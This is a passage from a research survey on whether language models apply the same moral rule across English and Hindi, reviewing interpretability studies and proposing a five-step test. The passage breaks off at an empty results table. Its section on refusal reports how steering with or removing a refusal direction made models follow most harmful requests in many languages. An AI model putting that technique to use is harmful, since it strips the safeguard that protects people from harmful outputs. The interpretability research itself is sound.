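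Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the language of the output from its content. They chose passages that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good translation into the bad one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied in a state from an unrelated passage, which carried the same language instruction but different content.

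Copying a state had little effect in the early layers. At layers 15 and 16 of the model's 34, a state from a translation into English made the output switch to English, and a state from an unrelated passage worked just as well. A state from the same passage began to work better only at layer 17, which means it was now supplying content. A specific target language other than English emerged at about layer 24. Two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, showed the same order.

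In these models, then, English seems to be the default output language before the content becomes available at that position. This could also explain why intermediate states decode into English, since they may carry a signal to write in English alongside content that isn't English. The experiment doesn't show that the content is language-neutral, though, because a switch in output language isn't evidence of how the model represents a dog or a promise.

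Other findings also count against the idea that models route everything through English. Nguyen and colleagues found that their translation feature worked even when the instructions and both languages were non-English. In the one model whose training data Boguraev and colleagues could examine, the languages that exchanged most with others had the most typical grammar, and the amount of training text was generally a weaker predictor. Ifergan and colleagues also tested a version of Mistral with extra training in Hebrew and English. If it answered Hebrew questions by looking up an English fact, editing facts in English should have changed its Hebrew answers, but only 6% of the edits did. None of this is decisive, because the editing method may have been too narrow to detect a connection and the grammar study compared only 7 to 13 languages.

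Layer maps and feature swaps provide evidence only about the format in which a model represents a consideration, so even finding a neutral format wouldn't show where the model learned it. Researchers would need to trace or change the training data to find out whether Hindi writing contributed anything.

### What may carry over to moral judgments

Several of these methods depend on correct answers. Bogdanov and Huang could keep the problems that a model solved in every language, and Ifergan and colleagues could edit facts that a model already recalled correctly. With moral dilemmas, a researcher could keep the cases where a model's verdicts agree across languages, but those will mostly be easy cases, where many rules give the same answer.

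A wrong fact is also much more distinctive than a changed verdict. If an edit made in English changes the Hindi answer to "Cairo", there is hardly any explanation except that the edit altered that fact. An edit that changes a Hindi verdict to "wrong" may have altered a moral consideration, but it may also have made the model harsher in general or more inclined to say "no".

Copying hidden states has a similar problem. On a four-option reading test, Qian and Scherrer copied states from a language in which the model had answered correctly into one in which it had not. Accuracy was 22% when they copied at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. The copied state may have contained an understanding of the passage, or just the letter of the right option, which was the same in both languages. Similarly, if a researcher copies a state from an English run on the footbridge dilemma into a Hindi run and the verdict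 changes, the state may have contained only the verdict "wrong" and no reason for it.

The results for facts may also underestimate how much a model shares across languages when it applies a general rule. A model can memorise a single fact, such as a birthplace, separately in each language. Harm used as a means, however, can occur in any number of stories, just as plural verbs can occur in any number of sentences. In this respect a moral consideration is more like grammar, for which there is good causal evidence of sharing. But plural verbs are common in the training text of every language that has them, while text that distinguishes means from side effects is rare and probably mostly in English. Training may therefore be much less likely to produce a shared representation of that distinction.

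The grammar method can be used without knowing which moral judgments are correct. It needs pairs of stories that differ in one respect, like those about Ned and Oscar, and a model that gives the two stories different verdicts, because the method finds its direction by changing one verdict into the other.

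## Whether models have internal moral representations that work in every language

Some directions that control grammar in one language also work in others, so moral directions might too. But it is harder to tell whether a direction represents something moral. Researchers could be fairly sure what the grammar directions represented because their sentence pairs differed in little except a grammatical feature, such as whether the subject was singular or plural. A model can use the same moral abstraction in English and Hindi only if it has one, and nearly all the research on whether models have moral abstractions uses English text.

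### Directions for moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Seven had been trained only to continue text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. The researchers collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and about 200 more in which someone merely breaks a social convention. For each foundation, they computed a direction as the average difference between the hidden states for its scenarios and those for comparison scenarios.

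To check these directions, the researchers used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far each post's hidden state lay along a direction, without showing the model the label. In the seven models without further training, all five directions separated the labelled posts from comparison posts, but the separation was often slight. The researchers report only that, for every direction, a labelled post scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time at the layer where the separation was greatest. Guessing would give 50%.

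Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the hidden state while the models answered the questionnaire by Atari and colleagues. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation moved roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, partly because they chose the layer for each combination by how well it responded to steering. In four models they also steered with groups of ten sparse autoencoder features, which moved the scores more than the full direction did in 17 of 20 combinations. Some of these features were quite specific, such as separate care features for physical suffering and emotional distress in one Llama model.

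This is good evidence that models encode something related to each foundation and that what they encode can change their answers. But those answers were questionnaire ratings, and in the older comparison by Nunes and colleagues, models' ratings of moral principles poorly predicted their judgments of scenarios.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared such directions in three small open models for six foundations (the same five plus liberty). For each foundation, a probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones, and the probe's weights gave a direction. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a model had a single detector for all moral content, the six directions would nearly coincide. If it stored the foundations as unrelated, their average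 similarity would be near 0.

In the main model, the average was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes trained in the same way on non-moral properties. The moral directions therefore differ from one another but share something that the non-moral directions lack.

What they have in common may not be moral, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged and invite judgment. Of the non-moral properties (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), only sentiment is clearly evaluative, so a component shared by all evaluative concepts would hardly have raised the average for this set.

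The study also shows that using the same contrast sentences can make probe directions more similar. When the non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences for contrast, the average similarity of their directions rose to 0.53, about twice the figure for the moral probes. Likewise, if a researcher contrasts moral stories with the same neutral stories in English and in Hindi translation, the two directions may look alike partly because of the neutral stories.

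Probes for individual foundations also reveal little about how a model represents hard cases. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as care against authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The two foundations' directions accounted on average for about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. Most of what distinguishes a dilemma from neutral text must therefore lie elsewhere in the hidden state. Even a perfect care direction would not show whether a model uses the means rule or the force rule.

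### Moral judgment or judgment in general

Suppose a component changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The component could be responding to the moral content, to any sentence that calls for someone's conduct to be judged, or just to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these explanations.

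They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier words to later ones. In each of 14 models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, they used an older set of 73 moral pairs to pick the ten heads that seemed most involved in moral answers. They then tested those heads on new pairs of phrases, in which changing one to three words makes the phrase describe something worse:

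| What the pair is about | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | comforting a crying child | mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | inspecting the tent before a camping trip | forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | greeting the host at a party | avoiding the host |
| Taste | trimming the hedges of a historic mansion | hacking the hedges |
| Evidence | verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | trusting the statistic |

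Other pairs described things, such as a harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept the 227 on which enough raters agreed. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved one of the other four standards, and 40 described things.

The models completed each phrase twice, once after "is morally" and once after "is". The score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "right" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the model on the worse version, copied in that head's output from the better version and recorded how much the score changed. They then calculated each head's share of the effect:

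share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effect| over all heads

Shares matter because some kinds of pair produce larger effects in every head. Suppose a model has two heads, with effects of 0.30 and 0.10 on a moral pair and 0.15 and 0.05 on an etiquette pair. Both heads have twice the effect on the moral pair, so the first head's share of the total is 75% on both pairs. In an early comparison of moral pairs with pairs about things, 442 of the 512 heads in one Llama model had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, but it would have been a mistake to call all of them moral heads.

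If the ten heads were specific to morality, their combined share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs judged by the other four standards, such as those about tents and party manners. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs.

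The models' preferences partly depended on these heads. When the prompt included "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs for the other standards. The result also held for 400 one-sentence scenarios that the researchers hadn't written, taken from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

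Even "judgment of conduct" may be too narrow a description of what the heads do. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad just happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt didn't include "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. The heads seem to help a model classify things as good or bad, particularly when a person is involved.

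The result doesn't hold for every way of asking for a verdict. When the models had to choose between the two versions, labelled A and B, only about half were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets.

### Features that respond to "morally"

The word "morally" turned out to matter most for sparse autoencoder features. Before testing the new pairs, Liga and colleagues had found 91 features in one layer of a small Llama model that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in words such as "typically", so the researchers exchanged the endings. The table shows how active the features were on average:

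| What the prompt is about | Ending in "morally" | Ending in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| A moral matter | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| A neutral matter | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Changing the last word affected the features' activity much more than changing the subject did. The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 autoencoders, which came from seven of the models. When a phrase about the weather or a harvest ended in "is morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active as for a moral phrase.

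A study that compared only moral prompts ending in "morally" with neutral prompts ending in something else would have reported dozens of moral features. Most autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so these results don't show that the models themselves lack moral features.

### What is specifically moral

Liga and colleagues found that models distinguish moral matters from others. The models were asked to complete phrases followed by "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the phrases, they gave the highest probability to the standard that human raters had chosen. Guessing among the five standards would give 20%.

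This information had a small effect on the verdicts. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers estimated the direction in the hidden state that leads towards words such as "morality" and "ethics". In seven of those models, removing that direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, while preferences on the other pairs weakened less or stayed the same. In four Llama models, the researchers also found a few hundred neurons whose removal weakened moral preferences by 5% to 9% and had little effect on other preferences.

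The researchers tested what those neurons respond to by writing pairs that differ in who might get hurt. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. Removing the neurons weakened both judgments by almost the same amount, so the neurons seem to respond to the danger more than to the moral standard. But the hidden states did reflect the difference, because a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral member of 90% of these matched pairs without further training.

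These results fit the representational reading of "applies the same abstraction" much better than the causal one. The models encode whether a matter is moral, but in the tests that removed this information, it contributed only a few per cent to the verdict. This is compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who added moral directions to the hidden state, because a direction can have a large effect when amplified and still do little in an ordinary run.

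But recognising a matter as moral is different from applying a moral rule. The words that differ in these pairs largely determine the answer, since "mocking" sounds bad whatever comes next. A model doesn't need a rule about harm as a means to prefer comforting a child. If a model detects that someone is using a person as a means, it could do so in earlier layers and pass the result to the same heads that help it judge party manners. A person may likewise express disapproval of theft and rudeness in the same way while applying a separate rule to each.

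### What a component shared across languages might be

Liga and colleagues used only English phrases. Suppose a researcher repeats the experiment in Hindi and finds that the same ten heads affect the verdicts. If the heads also affect verdicts about tents and hedges as much in Hindi as they do in English, the researcher has found a shared mechanism for judging things good or bad, which doesn't show that the model applies the same moral abstraction in both languages.

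The invented model that follows the means rule in English and the force rule in Hindi could have that mechanism too. One part of the network would detect harm used as a means in English stories, and another would detect force in Hindi stories. Both would feed the same ten heads, which would favour "wrong" in English and *galat* in Hindi. Copying the heads' output from an English story about a push into a Hindi run on the switch dilemma could change the answer from "permissible" to "wrong". The same would happen in a model that uses the means rule in both languages, so this experiment could not distinguish the two models.

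A direction for approval would have the same problem. Liga and colleagues calculated one from the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, without the moral pairs. Adding it to the hidden state made all 14 models more approving of moral conduct as well. If an English direction made Hindi verdicts on the footbridge dilemma more lenient, it might do the same for Hindi verdicts on bad manners or a poor harvest.

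Shared features might also respond to a cue word in the prompt. The features that responded to "morally" were about four fifths as active when the prompt ended in "ethically", half as active for "socially" and a third as active for "logically". Features that respond to an English synonym might well respond to a Hindi translation too. They would then be active in both languages whenever a researcher asked for a moral verdict, whatever the story was about.

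Finding a shared component is therefore weak evidence for a shared moral abstraction unless the researcher has also tested the component on judgments that aren't moral. None of this makes such an abstraction less likely to exist.

### Value concepts in sixteen languages

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare such directions across languages. It covered commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness in 16 languages, not including Hindi. The models it studied are now old: Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English; an early version of Qwen, trained mainly on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, whose training data had a more balanced mix of languages.

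For each concept, they used Google Translate to translate pairs of English texts, one positive and one negative. In each language, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states of the positive and negative texts, which gave a direction for the concept. They then tested this direction on new pairs, counting a success when the positive text lay further along it than the negative text. Chance alone would produce a success half the time.

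The directions worked well above chance in every language the models had seen in training. The largest BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% accuracy in 10 of its 12 languages. Even the smallest model reached about 65% in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of its training data.

Xu and colleagues also tested directions from one language on text in another. They counted a concept as transferring from language A to language B only if A's direction did at least as well on B's texts as B's own direction did:

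accuracy of A's direction on B ≥ accuracy of B's direction on B

By this standard, transfer in Llama 2 and Qwen went mostly one way, from the languages that dominated the training data to the others. In BLOOMZ it was more balanced, except for the languages with the least data.

One-way transfer can appear even when two languages share the same direction. Suppose English and Hungarian do, but the researcher's estimate of the direction is less accurate in Hungarian because the model understands Hungarian less well. The English estimate might sort 82% of the Hungarian pairs correctly and the Hungarian estimate only 78%, so the concept counts as transferring from English to Hungarian. On English pairs, the English estimate might score 90% and the Hungarian one 80%, so the concept would not count as transferring back, even though the Hungarian estimate works well in English. One-way transfer therefore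 needn't mean that the model has a usable concept in English and only a dependent copy elsewhere. Xu and colleagues report that differences in accuracy between languages don't fully explain their pattern, but their definition makes one-way transfer easy to find.

In Llama 2, the English directions were less similar to those of the other languages than those were to each other, but English was still the best source for transfer. The similarity between two directions is therefore an unreliable guide to how well one can replace the other, as was also true for arithmetic features.

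After the researchers grouped languages by amount of training data, related languages also tended to have more similar value directions. The correlation between language relatedness and direction similarity ranged from 0.36 to 0.78 across the nine models. If the directions contained only a language-independent moral concept, their similarity shouldn't depend on whether two languages belong to the same family. The pattern resembles the one for grammar, where directions transferred better between languages with similar structures.

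Each concept in the study contrasts a positive text with a negative one, so the direction for deontology could be largely a direction for good and bad, a problem that Liga and colleagues later identified. Comparing it with directions for non-moral evaluation would help distinguish the two, but the study didn't include any. Because each language used translations of the same training pairs, some of the similarity between the languages' directions could also come from the particular stories.

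### Refusal

The best evidence of steering across languages concerns refusal. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that a single direction in the hidden state controls this behaviour.

Xu and colleagues used their harmfulness direction to stop Llama 2 models from refusing. In 11 languages other than English, the 7-billion-parameter model followed an average of 6.4% of harmful instructions without steering. It followed 97.4% when steered with each language's own direction, and nearly as many, 93.9%, when steered with the English direction.

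Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They removed an English refusal direction while models responded to harmful requests in other languages, then did the same with directions from three other languages. The directions transferred almost perfectly between languages in which the models had learned to refuse reliably.

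In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) points out that Yoruba was the only truly low-resource language in that study, and that transfer there was limited. She repeated the method on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Refusal directions from languages in which the model was at least partly safety-aligned transferred broadly, but those from languages in which it was strongly misaligned didn't reliably change refusal in any language, including other misaligned ones. The similarity between two directions only partly predicted how well they transferred.

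When a direction extracted in one language fails to transfer to another, the failure is hard to interpret. If a model rarely refuses in some language, its hidden states in that language may contain little that drives refusal, so a refusal direction extracted from them could be mostly noise. A moral direction extracted from a language with little training data could fail to transfer for the same reason, even if the model uses that direction in languages with more training data.

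Refusal concerns what the model itself will do in response to a request, while a moral verdict assesses an act, so the success with refusal is not evidence about moral judgment. A model can condemn the footbridge push and still discuss it, or refuse to discuss a dilemma without having judged it.

Refusal is also a single behaviour that many kinds of request can trigger, so the direction doesn't have to encode why a request is harmful. A model could use one method to recognise requests about theft in English and another in Hindi, and still refuse both through the same direction. Safety training puts strong pressure on the model to develop such a direction, but no comparable pressure to develop one for the difference between means and side effects.

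### Steering moral judgments across languages

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) steered something closer to a particular moral consideration in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with English dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule and added details that tend to affect people's judgments. Some details stated the benefits of breaking the rule, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with someone close, such as the reader's family. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more likely to favor breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

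They then looked for the source of this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. For each dilemma, they subtracted the hidden state for the original version from the hidden state for the version with the added detail. They averaged these differences to get one direction for each kind of detail, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the detail had made the model more likely to break the rule.

Adding or subtracting these directions changed the verdicts on 32 dilemmas the researchers had set aside. For family ties, the added detail had an effect of about 6 percentage points without steering. On the researchers' fitted line, this effect rose to about 14 points at the strongest positive setting and fell to about −3 at the strongest negative one. The steered model also scored 1 to 3 points lower on tests of general ability, a fairly modest drop.

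A direction for family ties is much more specific than one for care, and a model might use it in several languages. Sauter and Schirmer worked only in English and called it an open question whether such a direction would work in another language. A short search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that answered this question. It also found none that steered, patched or removed any other moral representation across languages and measured moral verdicts, though a longer search might find one.

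There is some reason to expect the English direction to work in other languages, at least those with plenty of training data. Directions for refusal work across languages, and *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that directions for metaphor, irony and other figures of speech have components that work in several languages. Since directions for such different behaviours can transfer, it would be slightly surprising if one for willingness to break a rule for one's family could not.

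Even if the transfer succeeds, the family direction might partly encode a readiness to break rules for any reason, because the method gives more weight to dilemmas in which the model became readier to break the rule. Adding the direction in Hindi could then make the model more willing to lie for a stranger as well as for a brother. The transfer would be better evidence of a shared consideration if the family direction had little effect on Hindi dilemmas where family is irrelevant.

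The English results also leave some doubt about whether the model has a single representation of family ties that could transfer to other languages. If it does, replacing strangers with family should change the hidden state in a similar way in every dilemma. The average cosine similarity between these changes was only 0.13 in the question format used to build the direction, compared with about 0.20 for the other two kinds of detail. Some of the variation must come from the dilemmas' different wording, and even 0.13 is higher than unrelated directions would usually give in so large a space. The model may have a weak common representation of family ties, or several that are specific to certain kinds of story. In either case, an English direction averaged across dilemmas could change Hindi verdicts.

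## How to test whether the same moral abstraction is applied

Researchers already have most of the methods needed to test whether a model applies the same moral rule in English and Hindi, but have mainly used them separately and on other subjects. The five steps below combine these methods. The first two need only the model's answers, while the other three need access to its hidden states or weights. The example is again the invented model that in English condemns harm used as a means and in Hindi condemns harm by personal force. At the start, the researcher knows only that its verdicts on the push and the switch match across the two languages.

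### Step 1: Write cases that separate the rival rules

The researcher first lists the rules that could explain the matching verdicts and works out what each implies for each kind of case. Four candidates are the means rule, the force rule, a rule against harm that involves both, and a rule against deliberately moving someone into danger. Three kinds of case are enough to separate them:

| Case | Means rule | Force rule | Rule that needs both | Moving rule |
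|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor: Joe drops the workman onto the track by remote control | wrong | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| Collision: Joe, running to a switch, knocks a man off the footbridge | permissible | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Loop: Ned sends the train onto a side track, where a man's body slows it down | wrong | permissible | permissible | permissible |

No two columns are the same, so if a model followed one of these rules without mistakes, its answers would show which rule it was following. Real models make mistakes, so the researcher needs several stories of each kind, in settings as different as a factory and a ship.

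Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, their analyses and how they would interpret each possible outcome before giving any model their new phrases. The same precaution makes sense here, because someone who has already seen the verdicts can nearly always find a rule that fits them.

An English writer and a Hindi writer should each write stories from the same specification, such as "one person dies, five live, the death is what saves them, and the agent uses a machine". Translators then put every story into the other language. If the model judges the English and Hindi versions differently, whichever language the story was first written in, the language is probably responsible. If the Hindi writer's stories get different verdicts from the English writer's in both languages, the stories' content is more likely the cause.

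Bilingual readers who don't know the rival rules then check each version by answering factual questions, such as whether the five would have lived if the man had not been there, or whether Joe's own muscles supplied the force. Liga and colleagues kept a phrase pair only if at least four of their five raters chose the version intended to be better and at least four saw the intended kind of standard in it. A similar rule would work here.

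An automatic check of the translations is not enough. Li and colleagues scored the similarity of their translations with a language model and had two bilingual speakers check a sample. Some stories got low or moderate scores because the translator had replaced an idiom or the name of a platform, though the meaning was the same. The opposite error matters more for this test, and such a program could make it by giving a high score to two versions whose only difference is that one says Joe pushes the man "so that" his body stops the trolley.

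Some moral words have no close equivalent in another language. *Dharma*, for instance, can mean duty, law, religion or right conduct, and no English word covers all of these. A researcher can describe a situation, such as what a son has promised his father, in plain words in both languages, then write a second Hindi version that differs only by including the word *dharma*. If the model gives the same verdict on both plain versions but a different one when *dharma* is included, it is responding to the word or to something the plain description left out.

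A similar problem can arise with an English category. Li and colleagues found that their scores for "authority" were odd because their Reddit stories were mostly about families and their Chinese ones mostly about institutions. Splitting the category based on the Confucian distinction between *xiào* (filial piety) and *zhōng* (institutional loyalty) improved their predictions of the verdicts.

The answer words need care too. A researcher who is unsure whether *galat* or *anuchit* is the right word for "wrong" can use both, and can also ask the model which of two acts is worse.

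### Step 2: Change one consideration at a time

Next, the researcher writes matched pairs of stories in each language. In some pairs, only the role of the harm changes, as in the stories about Ned and Oscar. In others, Joe uses either his hands or a machine. The researcher measures how likely the model is to answer "wrong" to each version, either by reading its word probabilities or by asking it many times. Li and colleagues ran each model once per story with randomness switched off. This shows whether a verdict changed, but not how close it came to changing.

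The invented model might give these results:

| Change to the story | Probability of "wrong" in English | Probability of "wrong" in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| The harm becomes a means | 0.20 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| The harm comes to involve personal force | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.70 |

The researcher has to compare these changes with the effect of harmless rewording. Suppose paraphrasing a story typically moves the probability up or down by 0.10. A change of 0.08 in one Hindi pair could then be due to wording alone. Over 25 pairs, however, random changes partly cancel out, and the typical error in the average falls to about 0.10/√25 = 0.02. An average change of 0.08 would therefore be real but small, and the model would be giving a little weight to means even in Hindi.

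Comparing changes in probability can be misleading if the model is more lenient in one language. Suppose making the harm a means raises another model's probability of "wrong" from 0.27 to 0.73 in English, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 in Hindi. The Hindi change looks about half as large, but in log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), the change is about 2 in both languages. The model gives the same weight to whether the harm is a means, but has a higher threshold for "wrong" in Hindi. Survey researchers separate loadings from intercepts for the same reason.

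The test should also vary the language the model reasons in separately from the language of the story, as Li and colleagues did. This isn't always possible, since two of their 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to. Results from one set of stories also may not generalise. Of the nine models they could test fully, Li and colleagues classed four as context-dependent, meaning that the relative importance of the reasoning language and the story language changed between the Reddit and Chinese stories.

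### Step 3: Train a probe in one language and test it in the other

Verdicts can show that the model behaves as if it gave the same weight in both languages to whether a harm was a means. To find out whether it also encodes this distinction in the same way, the researcher records its hidden state at the end of each Hindi story, before the question. The researcher then trains a probe on these states to detect whether the harm was a means, and tests it on English stories.

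The training stories must include harm as a means and harm as a side effect, each with and without force, in equal numbers. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the probe has learned to detect means or force. The stories must also include wrong acts where the harm is a side effect and acceptable acts where it is a means, so that the probe can't rely on the verdict. For example, if Joe diverts a trolley to save his bicycle and kills a man on the other track, the act is wrong although the death is only a side effect. Taking a little blood from a volunteer to save a patient uses a slight harm as a means, but most people would accept it.

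A probe can also succeed because of what it learns in training rather than what the model represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a long, unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be, since a complex one may memorise its examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels. Here, the researcher could give each setting (the factory, the ship, the hospital) a random label shared by all its stories. If the probe reached 82% accuracy on means and 74% on the random labels, most of its success could come from recognising settings.

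A simpler protection is to test the probe only on settings it has never seen, where a probe trained on random labels should score about 50%. For example, a probe trained on Hindi factory stories would have to work on English hospital stories. The researcher should first subtract each language's average hidden state, because an overall difference between English and Hindi states could otherwise hide a shared distinction. The researcher can then compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained and tested in English.

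Even perfect transfer would show only that the information is present, not that the verdict depends on it. A model needs information about why Joe dropped the workman just to summarise the story or write the next sentence. Liga and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a matter as moral and using that information in the verdict.

### Step 4: Patch the consideration from one language into the other

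To find out whether the model uses what it encodes, the researcher has to change the encoded information and see whether the verdict changes too. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a theory for this kind of experiment. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that might describe the model and matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the model's internal state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the model.

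A simple algorithm for the means rule has two variables:

- M: is serious harm to someone a means to the agent's goal?
- B: does the good outweigh the harm?

It gives the verdict "wrong" if M is yes or B is no, and "permissible" otherwise.

An interchange intervention uses two stories, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base story but gives M the value it has in the source story. The researcher then runs the network on the base story, replacing the values of the part that matches M with those from a run on the source story. The intervention succeeds if the network and the algorithm give the same verdict. Geiger and colleagues call the proportion of successes interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers can hope only for an approximate match in large language models.

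If the model applies the means rule in both languages, patching M from a Hindi story into an English one should give these results:

| English base | Hindi source | Base verdict alone | Source verdict alone | Verdict after patching M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Trapdoor | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Trapdoor | Switch | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Trapdoor | Bicycle: Joe kills a man as a side effect of saving his bicycle | wrong | wrong | permissible |

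The bicycle case is the most informative. Both stories lead to "wrong" on their own, but setting M to "no" in the English trapdoor story makes the death a side effect of saving five people, which the algorithm permits. A patch that copied the Hindi verdict, or a general impression that something bad had happened, would leave the answer at "wrong".

The researcher has to patch in both directions. Suppose the invented model encodes whether a killing is a means to an end in the same format in both languages, but uses this information only for its English verdicts. Patching M from the Hindi trapdoor story into the English switch story would change the English verdict to "wrong", even though the model had called the trapdoor killing permissible in Hindi. This would look like a shared rule. Only a patch from English into Hindi would show that the rule isn't shared, because the Hindi verdict wouldn't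 change.

A model is unlikely to represent a consideration in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search therefore adjusts a direction, or a small set of directions, until swapping activations along it produces the predicted verdicts, much as in the grammar experiments by Boguraev and colleagues. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits this method with making interchange interventions practical in large language models.

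To test whether a model uses the same moral variable in English and Hindi, the researcher should search for directions using only pairs in one language, because a search that included mixed pairs might find directions that happen to connect two separate variables. The researcher then applies the directions to English–Hindi pairs in new settings. The end of the story is a good place to swap, because Hindi usually puts the verb last, so the two versions don't correspond word by word.

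One way to summarise the result is a transfer ratio. This is only an illustration, not an established measure:

transfer ratio = (cross-language success − control) / (within-language success − control)

Success is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted verdict. The control is the success rate with unrelated donors, the stories the values come from. If half the swaps should change the verdict and half should not, a patch that does nothing will succeed 50% of the time. Suppose that patches between English stories succeed 85% of the time and patches from Hindi into English 60% of the time:

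(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.29

Patching from Hindi has 29% of the effect of patching from English. With 200 Hindi-to-English swaps, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 53% to 67%, rather than the observed 60%, so the ratio could be between about 0.1 and 0.5. The ratio also means little when within-language patching barely works. Success rates of 52% across languages and 54% within a language would give a ratio of 0.5, but neither differs much from the rate without patching.

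A difference in threshold between languages can also lower the ratio. If the model is more lenient in Hindi, a patch can move the log-odds as far as it does in English without changing the verdict, so the researcher should report both the change in log-odds and whether the verdict changed.

### Step 5: Change the rule by training in one language

Unlike patching, which changes a single run, training changes the model itself. Ifergan and colleagues edited facts in a model in one language and checked whether the changes appeared in other languages. A researcher could do something similar with a moral rule.

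The researcher trains two copies of the model on Hindi stories. One copy learns that harming someone as a means to an end is acceptable, and the other learns that harming someone by personal force is acceptable. The two training sets contain the same amount of Hindi and the same number of "wrong" labels. The researcher then tests both copies on English stories in new settings. Comparing the copies removes most general effects of the Hindi training, such as greater leniency or a preference for one answer.

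Suppose the original model condemns 80% of English trapdoor killings, the copy trained on means condemns 50%, and the copy trained on force condemns 76%. The 26-point gap between the two copies would be good evidence that the Hindi training on means affected something that English verdicts depend on. The invented model should show no such gap, because its Hindi verdicts don't depend on means.

Ifergan and colleagues also checked whether an edit worked for other wordings of the fact and whether it left unrelated facts unchanged. On average, models still answered more than 70% of the unrelated questions correctly, so the edits could still have damaged many unrelated facts. A moral version of the test needs the same checks. The trained copy should apply its new rule to Hindi stories it hasn't seen, and its verdicts on theft or lying should change little.

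Training could also create a connection between the languages that the original model lacked, so this step is weaker evidence than patching about how that model worked. But the two methods have different weaknesses, so it's useful to have both.

### Controls

Steps 3 to 5 need several controls:

- Same-language donors show how well patching works at best. If patching between two English stories fails, a failure between Hindi and English tells the researcher nothing. Bogdanov and Huang used same-language swaps as a baseline and subtracted their effect from that of swaps between languages.
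- Unrelated donors, such as a Hindi story about a wedding where nobody gets hurt, show how much any disturbance changes the verdict.
- Non-moral norms, such as manners, show whether the component is specific to morality or carries a general evaluation.
- Removing cue words, such as "morally", its Hindi counterpart *naitik* and harsh verbs like "shoves", shows whether the component responds to the situation itself.
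- Separate stories for finding a component and for testing it prevent flattering results. Liga and colleagues found that components look more specifically moral on the pairs that researchers used to select them.

### What the possible results would mean

| Verdicts when one consideration changes | Patching and training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
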